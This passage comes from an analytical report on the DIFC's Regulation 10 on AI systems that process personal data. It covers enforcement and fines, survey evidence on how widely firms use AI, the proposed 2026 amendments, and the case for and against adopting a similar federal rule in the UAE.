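Because a breach of Regulation 10 is also a breach of the 2020 Law, Article 62 allows the Commissioner to impose a general fine, with no fixed ceiling, in proportion to the seriousness of the contravention and the risk of actual harm. This is the most direct penalty for conduct such as using an uncertified System for high-risk processing. The same conduct may also breach a specific duty in the Law itself. For example, an assistant that used passports for marketing would probably breach Article 9 on purposes, and the Commissioner could then impose a listed fine on top of the general one. A firm therefore cannot work out its maximum exposure from the schedule of fines, and it has little basis for estimating it until the Commissioner has decided some cases.

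Regulation 6.2 also counts false claims about certification as deceptive practices. A vendor that called its whole company "Regulation 10 certified" could breach this rule even if it held a genuine certificate for one product. Such claims are easy to check because there are so few approved certifiers.

People who suffer damage can also bring their own claims in the DIFC Courts, under the private right of action added in July 2025. The amendments remove any doubt that this right exists, but the change may be smaller than it sounds, since the DIFC's FAQs, which do not mention the amendments, already describe an application to the court for compensation under Article 64.

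The controller is liable for damage that unlawful processing causes. A processor is liable only if it has breached a duty aimed specifically at processors or the controller's lawful instructions. A vendor could therefore try to avoid liability under Regulation 10 by arguing that the duties of notice and evidence, which it shares with its customer, are not aimed specifically at processors. Proving loss will also be difficult. Someone who never received a proper notice about the assistant has a clear grievance but may have suffered no damage. The loss would be measurable if a biased risk profile had kept that person out of a profitable fund.

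### When enforcement began, and against how many

The safest date to give for the start of Regulation 10 enforcement is early 2026, probably January, since no DIFC notice setting an exact day seems to be public. Before any certification body existed, Waystone reported that the DIFC planned to begin enforcement "early in 2026". In November 2025, Pinsent Masons wrote that "key Regulation 10 compliance deadlines" were approaching. Vanta dates full enforcement to January 2026, and Noqta gives 1 January 2026 as the compliance deadline.

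The enforcement date matters less in law than these accounts suggest. Regulation 10 has bound firms since 1 September 2023, and a regulator that postpones enforcement does not suspend that duty or stop a court from applying it. From July 2025, a client harmed by an uncertified high-risk System could have sued while the Commissioner was still giving firms time to prepare.

The best evidence on how many firms this affects comes from the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), the centre's financial regulator. Its *Artificial Intelligence Survey 2025* (DFSA, 2025) found that 345 of the 661 firms that replied, or 52%, used AI in June 2025, up from 177 firms, or 33%, a year earlier. The response rate was 88%, so the figure is unlikely to be far off for the firms surveyed. By 2026 the share had reached 71%, according to 24.ae's *الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي يصل إلى 67% من الشركات المشاركة في "استطلاع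 دبي* (2026).

Not all of these firms run a System in the sense of Regulation 10, since some may use AI only on data that is not about people, such as market prices. Fewer still engage in high-risk processing. In 2025, 79% of uses were internal, in areas such as human resources, legal work and compliance, and only 29 firms called AI critical to part of their business. Internal uses can still put people at risk, since a bank's tool for ranking job applicants may decide whether somebody gets a job. The survey also leaves out companies that Regulation 10 covers but the DFSA does not regulate, such as the centre's shops and most of its technology firms.

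The 2026 results also give some indication of how many firms comply. Among AI users, 41% kept a register of their uses and another 31% were preparing one. Regulation 10 requires a register from everyone who runs a System on personal data, whether or not the use is high-risk. Many firms were therefore in breach of one of its simplest duties months after enforcement was due to begin, unless well over a third of AI users keep personal data out of their tools altogether. AI agents are also spreading, and 14% of respondents already had them in live use.

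In the 2025 survey, 526 firms asked the DFSA to clarify how existing rules apply to AI. Some also wanted new AI-specific rules for the DIFC, nearly two years after the DIFC had adopted Regulation 10. They may have meant financial regulation, which is the DFSA's job, but the request still suggests that Regulation 10 had made little impression on them.

The Commissioner's office starts at least 100 inspections a year by sending firms an automated questionnaire. The DFSA alone supervises 1,100 firms, according to Al Bayan's *دبي ملاذ آمن للشركات المالية في أوقات الأزمات* (2026). At the minimum rate, the office would need eleven years to inspect just these firms. It prioritizes firms by risk, based on their activity, number of employees, previous fines and notification status. The DIFC does not mention AI use among these factors, though its list is not exhaustive.

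The DIFC publishes decision notices and the number of fines, but no enforcement action under Regulation 10 is known. That is poor evidence that firms comply, because most settled complaints end in an apology or a release of information, and a questionnaire can reveal an uncertified System only if it includes a question about such Systems and the firm answers truthfully.

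## The 2026 revision and the case for and against a federal rule

On 18 June 2026, less than six months after enforcement was due to begin, the DIFC Authority proposed changes to Regulation 10. Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026 gave the public until 18 July to comment. Four days before the paper came out, the federal government had announced a new authority for AI and data, which could propose a rule for the mainland.

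In a press release published by Mid-East.Info, *DIFC Announces Consultation of amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026), the DIFC said it wanted stronger requirements to build safety into systems "in an AI‑native jurisdiction". Jacques Visser, still the Authority's chief legal officer, said in Gulf News that the rules had to stay practical and clear as uses of AI changed.

### Safety, and Systems with a physical form

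The main addition is "safety", which would join the five design concepts in Regulation 10.3.1. The law firm Hadef & Partners explains that designers and users of a System would need safeguards to identify how it uses data, assess risks of harm, including physical harm, and reduce discriminatory or biased outcomes. The concepts of ethics and fairness already cover bias, but physical harm is new. A System must follow the design concepts before anyone may use it commercially, so safety would presumably become a condition for all commercial Systems, not only high-risk ones.

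Physical harm is an odd subject for a data protection rule. A delivery robot in a DIFC office tower might recognise recipients by their faces. If it confuses two faces and hands a parcel to the wrong person, the mistake is clearly a data protection matter, but if it runs over somebody's foot, the injury may have nothing to do with personal data. A company fined for that injury might therefore argue that the rule goes beyond the purposes of the 2020 Law. A floor-cleaning machine with no camera could cause the same injury and fall outside Regulation 10.

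The DIFC also proposes to add the word "physical" to the clause on security, and to issue a guidance note on Systems that operate through a device. Under the note, people would have to be able to get the required notice through a common means of interaction, such as a voice-controlled assistant, so the robot could answer questions about what it does with faces. But guidance notes are not binding. The duty of notice covers "applications and website services", and whether a robot is an application is debatable, which a note cannot settle. People who pass the robot in the lobby also may not be its "users".

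### Notices, officers and outside certificates

A notice must currently name the codes, certifications or principles that a System's developers followed. The amendment would replace "principles" with the wider term "policy frameworks". If a System is so new that no suitable code exists, or the code is still in development, the notice would have to describe the privacy by design and by default measures the firm took to comply with Article 14(3) of the 2020 Law. The Commissioner and any relevant advisory body could ask for an impact assessment, or convene a review and audit body to recommend technical and governance changes.

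This would improve the notice. A new kind of AI agent may have no code of its own, in which case a firm could otherwise just write "none". A statement that the agent deletes passport scans after thirty days is also more useful to a client than the name of an international framework, because the client can hold the firm to that statement.

The ASO would need roughly the competence and authority of a data protection officer, plus regulatory, technical and organisational expertise in governing and certifying Systems. Hadef & Partners warns firms not to assume that their data protection officer qualifies. In a wealth management firm of thirty people, the compliance manager may also handle data protection, and the firm might have to train that person in a subject far from compliance or hire someone else.

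Firms that do not need an ASO would still have to make someone internally responsible for overseeing compliance. This change would affect more firms, since only those that use Systems commercially for high-risk processing must appoint an ASO. The burden should be small because a firm can usually give the task to an existing manager. The Commissioner would also know whom to ask about compliance.

The new Regulation 11 would empower the Commissioner to recognise accreditation and certification frameworks. Hadef & Partners expects that this may allow the DIFC to treat some outside schemes as equivalent to its own, so that a System with a robust certificate from elsewhere would not have to go through certification from the beginning. The onboarding assistant's vendor, which may sell the same product in several countries, could then avoid an entire audit. Recognition could also ease the shortage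 of certifiers.

The effect of recognising outside schemes depends on which ones the Commissioner chooses. A DIFC certificate covers one System. If an outside scheme examined only a company's management procedures, recognising it would make certification easier to get but less informative. Outside auditors would also have little reason to check the DIFC's condition that people define or approve every purpose of a high-risk System. A sensible compromise would be to accept the outside audit and test only what it left out.

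Hadef & Partners concludes that the proposals refine Regulation 10 without substantially restructuring it, and that they create no "wholly new compliance architecture". This seems right as a description of the text, but Regulation 11 could matter more in practice than its modest wording implies, because high-risk use will remain close to impossible if companies cannot get certificates. However, the firm mentions no change to the requirement that a System be "capable" of processing data only for permitted purposes, which is the hardest requirement for language models to meet.

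On 7 September 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026) reported that the DIFC Authority would consider the comments before finalising the proposals. There is no sign that the board had enacted them by early December, so firms should still follow the 2023 text. In 2023 the new rule came into force about three and a half months after the consultation ended, and more time than that has now passed since this consultation closed. That year the board also added the ASO after the public had commented, so firms would be unwise to redesign their governance around the June draft.

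### What binds companies on the mainland

The mainland has no general AI statute. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, AI falls under existing legislation, such as the Cybercrime Law, the Penal Code, the Civil Transactions Law and data protection law. The main federal statement on AI itself is the 2024 Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence. Chambers' *Building the World's First AI-Native Government* dates the charter to 2025 and identifies twelve core principles in it, including fairness, privacy, reliability and human control.

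Several of these resemble Regulation 10's design concepts, but the charter is not legally binding. The two documents therefore differ more in what a person can do about a breach than in their values.

The federal data protection law is the obvious instrument to fill this gap. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). The law took effect on 2 January 2022, but when Al Tamimi & Company wrote about the new authority, the government had still not issued the executive regulations that are supposed to supply the detail. Companies have six months to comply after the regulations appear, according to The Law Reporters' *Guarding Your Digital Footprint*. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) says that the government has not clearly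 designated anyone to supervise private companies, and that the data office meant to oversee the field never became fully operational.

Federal lawmakers have been more willing to bind companies on single subjects. Hadef & Partners' *Understanding and complying with the UAE Federal Data Protection Law* lists a 2025 decree-law on child digital safety among recent consumer protection statutes. A Cabinet resolution of 17 June 2026 then banned children under 15 from having personal social media accounts. Platforms must verify ages and may not use children's data for behavioural advertising or profiling, and a parent's consent does not lift the restrictions. Simmons & Simmons reports that the resolution gives platforms twelve months to comply and puts two existing regulators in charge. More than four years after the federal data protection law took effect, it still had no compliance deadline running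 and no working regulator.

A binding federal AI law for health care may come next. In May 2026 the Cabinet approved the drafting of a law on developing, licensing, accrediting, operating and using AI in the health sector, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The law would also cover liability and patients' rights. If passed, it would go further than Regulation 10 in some ways, such as licensing, which Regulation 10 does not provide for.

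### The new federal authority

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which some law firms call the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, combines the federal AI office, the telecommunications regulator's digital government arm, and the dormant data office. It reports to the Cabinet, and its chairman is Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI. The authority's functions include proposing legislation, setting standards and guidelines, and ensuring compliance "across federal entities", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*.

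Under the powers listed in the announcement, the authority could draft a federal Regulation 10 and send it to the Cabinet. It could not clearly adopt one, because the list mentions only proposing laws, or enforce it against a private company, because the federal entities on the list are government bodies. Its founding decree may give it wider powers. Al Tamimi & Company treats the question as open and says the authority's practical significance depends on whether it can make rules, supervise and enforce.

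Morgan Lewis reports that the market expects the authority to finish the executive regulations and start enforcing the data protection law, but considers it possible that AI governance and digital government will take priority over this work at first. Federal announcements since June give some reason for concern, because most are about the government's own use of AI. The Cabinet wants AI agents to run half of federal services and operations within two years. In September, a ministerial council reviewed plans for FedAI, a system that federal bodies can use to build and operate such agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates federal government AI*. The government unveiled FedAI at a Cabinet meeting on 25 November, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

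FedAI may make government agents safer and easier to audit, but it gives a bank's customers no rights against the bank. The new authority appears to have issued no rules for private companies in its first six months.

### Other models in the Gulf

Federal lawmakers who wanted to borrow a rule from the region would have few to choose from. Noqta calls Regulation 10 the Gulf's most specific set of binding obligations on AI systems. The DIFC went further in its 2024 award application to the Global Privacy Assembly, describing the rule as the first of its kind on personal data in AI systems.

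Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) is the closest comparison to the DIFC. According to Morgan Lewis, it has its own data protection regulations and a commissioner who, like the DIFC's, issues decisions and imposes sanctions. It does not appear to have a separate AI rule, so a firm there that used the onboarding assistant would be responsible for it under the general duties that apply to any data controller.

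Saudi Arabia has no AI statute either and applies its personal data protection law to AI, as Noqta notes. But it has a strong institution, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, which Al Tamimi & Company describes as central to the national approach. The UAE's new authority is more like this Saudi body than like the DIFC Commissioner.

The most serious challenge to the DIFC's claim comes from Qatar, whose central bank issued an AI guideline in 2024 for the financial firms it licenses. Those firms can hardly treat a guideline from their licensing authority as optional. The guideline is narrower than Regulation 10 because it covers only one industry, but it is also broader because it isn't limited to personal data. For example, a model that sets a bank's trading limits without using personal data could fall under the guideline but would be outside Regulation 10.

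Regulation 10 is therefore arguably the Gulf's most detailed binding rule on AI and personal data that applies across industries. The evidence that it leads in enforcement is much weaker, since no penalty under it is publicly known.

### Should the mainland adopt it?

Morgan Lewis, Al Tamimi & Company and Simmons & Simmons all discuss the new authority, but none of them proposes applying Regulation 10 to the mainland. Morgan Lewis comes closest by suggesting that the authority look at how the DIFC and ADGM commissioners enforce data protection. It describes building on their practice as "the most logical and constructive path forward", arguing that the federal law shares many principles with the DIFC and ADGM laws and that compliance would be simpler for companies operating both on the mainland and in the free zones. This argument concerns data protection in general, and the decisions and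 sanctions Morgan Lewis has in mind are not known to include any under Regulation 10.

Al Tamimi & Company takes no side on a federal rule. It sets out several options, including a comprehensive AI law, sector-specific rules, guidance, voluntary or mandatory standards, and a mix of these. It notes that any federal approach will have to fit with the free zones' existing regimes.

Nidal Al Tunaiji, a columnist in Al Bayan, argued in October 2026 for national legislation on AI. Al Tunaiji begins with a person whose future depends on an algorithm's decision, and asks who reviews that decision and who answers for a mistake. The column calls for a flexible legal system that divides responsibility among those who develop, operate and use AI. That division resembles Regulation 10's Providers, Operators and Deployers, but the column does not mention the DIFC, and a law could assign the same responsibilities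 quite differently.

These commentators have not made the rest of the case for extension, which is inferred from how the two regimes work. The strongest argument concerns rights. Suppose the wealth manager has a sister company on the mainland that uses the same assistant. An applicant to the DIFC firm is entitled to a detailed notice, can complain to the Commissioner about the outcome, and can sue for damage. An applicant to the sister company has, on paper, a right concerning automated decisions, but no working regulator to protect it. The assistant is equally likely to misjudge both applicants, so it is hard to see why only one should have a remedy.

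The goal of a single national baseline is a limited argument for a federal rule, because the DIFC is outside federal civil and commercial law. A federal Regulation 10 would exist alongside the DIFC's version, and the two could diverge whenever the DIFC's board amended its own. Companies might gain more from mutual recognition. If the federal government created a certification scheme, Regulation 11 could allow the Commissioner to accept its certificates, and the vendor could then sell the assistant inside and outside the DIFC after one audit.

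Supporters could also say that the text has been through three years of use and two public consultations. These have tested the drafting more than the results, because no certified System is publicly known. Federal drafters may learn most from the DIFC's mistakes, such as leaving the difference between an "affected" and a "relevant" party undefined.

### The case against

Supporters of soft law usually argue that it can keep up with technology. The charter's principles can be rewritten without waiting for legislation, whereas the DIFC has been revising Regulation 10 since June. Al Tunaiji, who wants legislation, also warns against rigid rules for a technology that changes quickly. But the federal government hopes to make lawmaking faster. A white paper it presented at Davos in January 2026 describes a future in which law and regulation no longer exist only as static documents. In Pinsent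 Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, the firm's lawyer Marie Chowdhry says she expects the rules to change more often if this happens. Speed would then be a weaker reason to prefer a charter that companies can ignore over binding law.

The shortage of certifiers is a stronger objection. The DIFC could tolerate an unenforced ban on high-risk use in the first year because it is a district of offices. On the mainland, the same clause could apply to private hospitals, schools and airlines. A hospital waiting for an auditor would have to switch off a useful diagnostic system or run it unlawfully, and if the government tolerated thousands of such breaches, companies would learn not to take the rule seriously.

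One can also argue for confining binding AI rules to the free zones as an experiment. Sophisticated firms there can bear the cost of mistakes, and the DIFC's special rule can be compared with ADGM's general one. The experiment could continue if the DIFC's rule were extended to the mainland, but the country would be committed to one design before the results were known. The argument works only if somebody collects those results. The DIFC could help by publishing how many Systems have certificates, how many people have complained about a System and what happened to their complaints.

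The most basic objection to copying Regulation 10 in federal law is that it would impose a restriction the federal government does not need. The DIFC's board could make an AI rule only within the limits of data protection law, but the federal government can pass a statute on AI directly. The planned health law, for example, can cover the licensing of an AI system and liability for injuries it causes, even when the injuries have nothing to do with personal data. For self-driving vehicles or industrial robots, too, a safety law would make more sense than a data protection rule stretched to cover physical harm.

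This objection counts against using Regulation 10 as the country's whole AI law, but not against extending the parts that deal with personal data, such as the notice, the register and the right to complain about an outcome. These need no certifiers, so the federal government could introduce them and leave certification for later.

### What a federal version would need

Regulation 10 fits on five pages because it relies on the 2020 Law for nearly everything else. On the mainland, the same text would rely on a data protection decree-law that still lacks the executive regulations meant to supply its details. The federal government would first have to issue those regulations and then let their six-month compliance period run. The government might save time by including AI notice and record-keeping duties in those regulations, if the decree-law's terms allow it, instead of starting a separate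 statute.

A federal rule would also need a regulator with express power over private companies. The new authority is the obvious candidate, but fining companies that use AI badly would conflict with its existing job of promoting AI across government and raising the digital economy's share of national output. The DIFC has a similar conflict because it markets itself as an AI-native centre, but its Commissioner at least has a statutory duty of independence. Staffing would also be difficult, since the Commissioner's minimum number of inspections is already small for one financial district.

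Mainland courts can already hear civil claims, but a federal version of Regulation 10 would need an explicit right to compensation, like the DIFC's, and a duty on companies to produce evidence about their Systems. Otherwise, an applicant who lost money because of a biased risk profile would have to bring the claim under general civil law and prove how a model they could not inspect had caused the loss.
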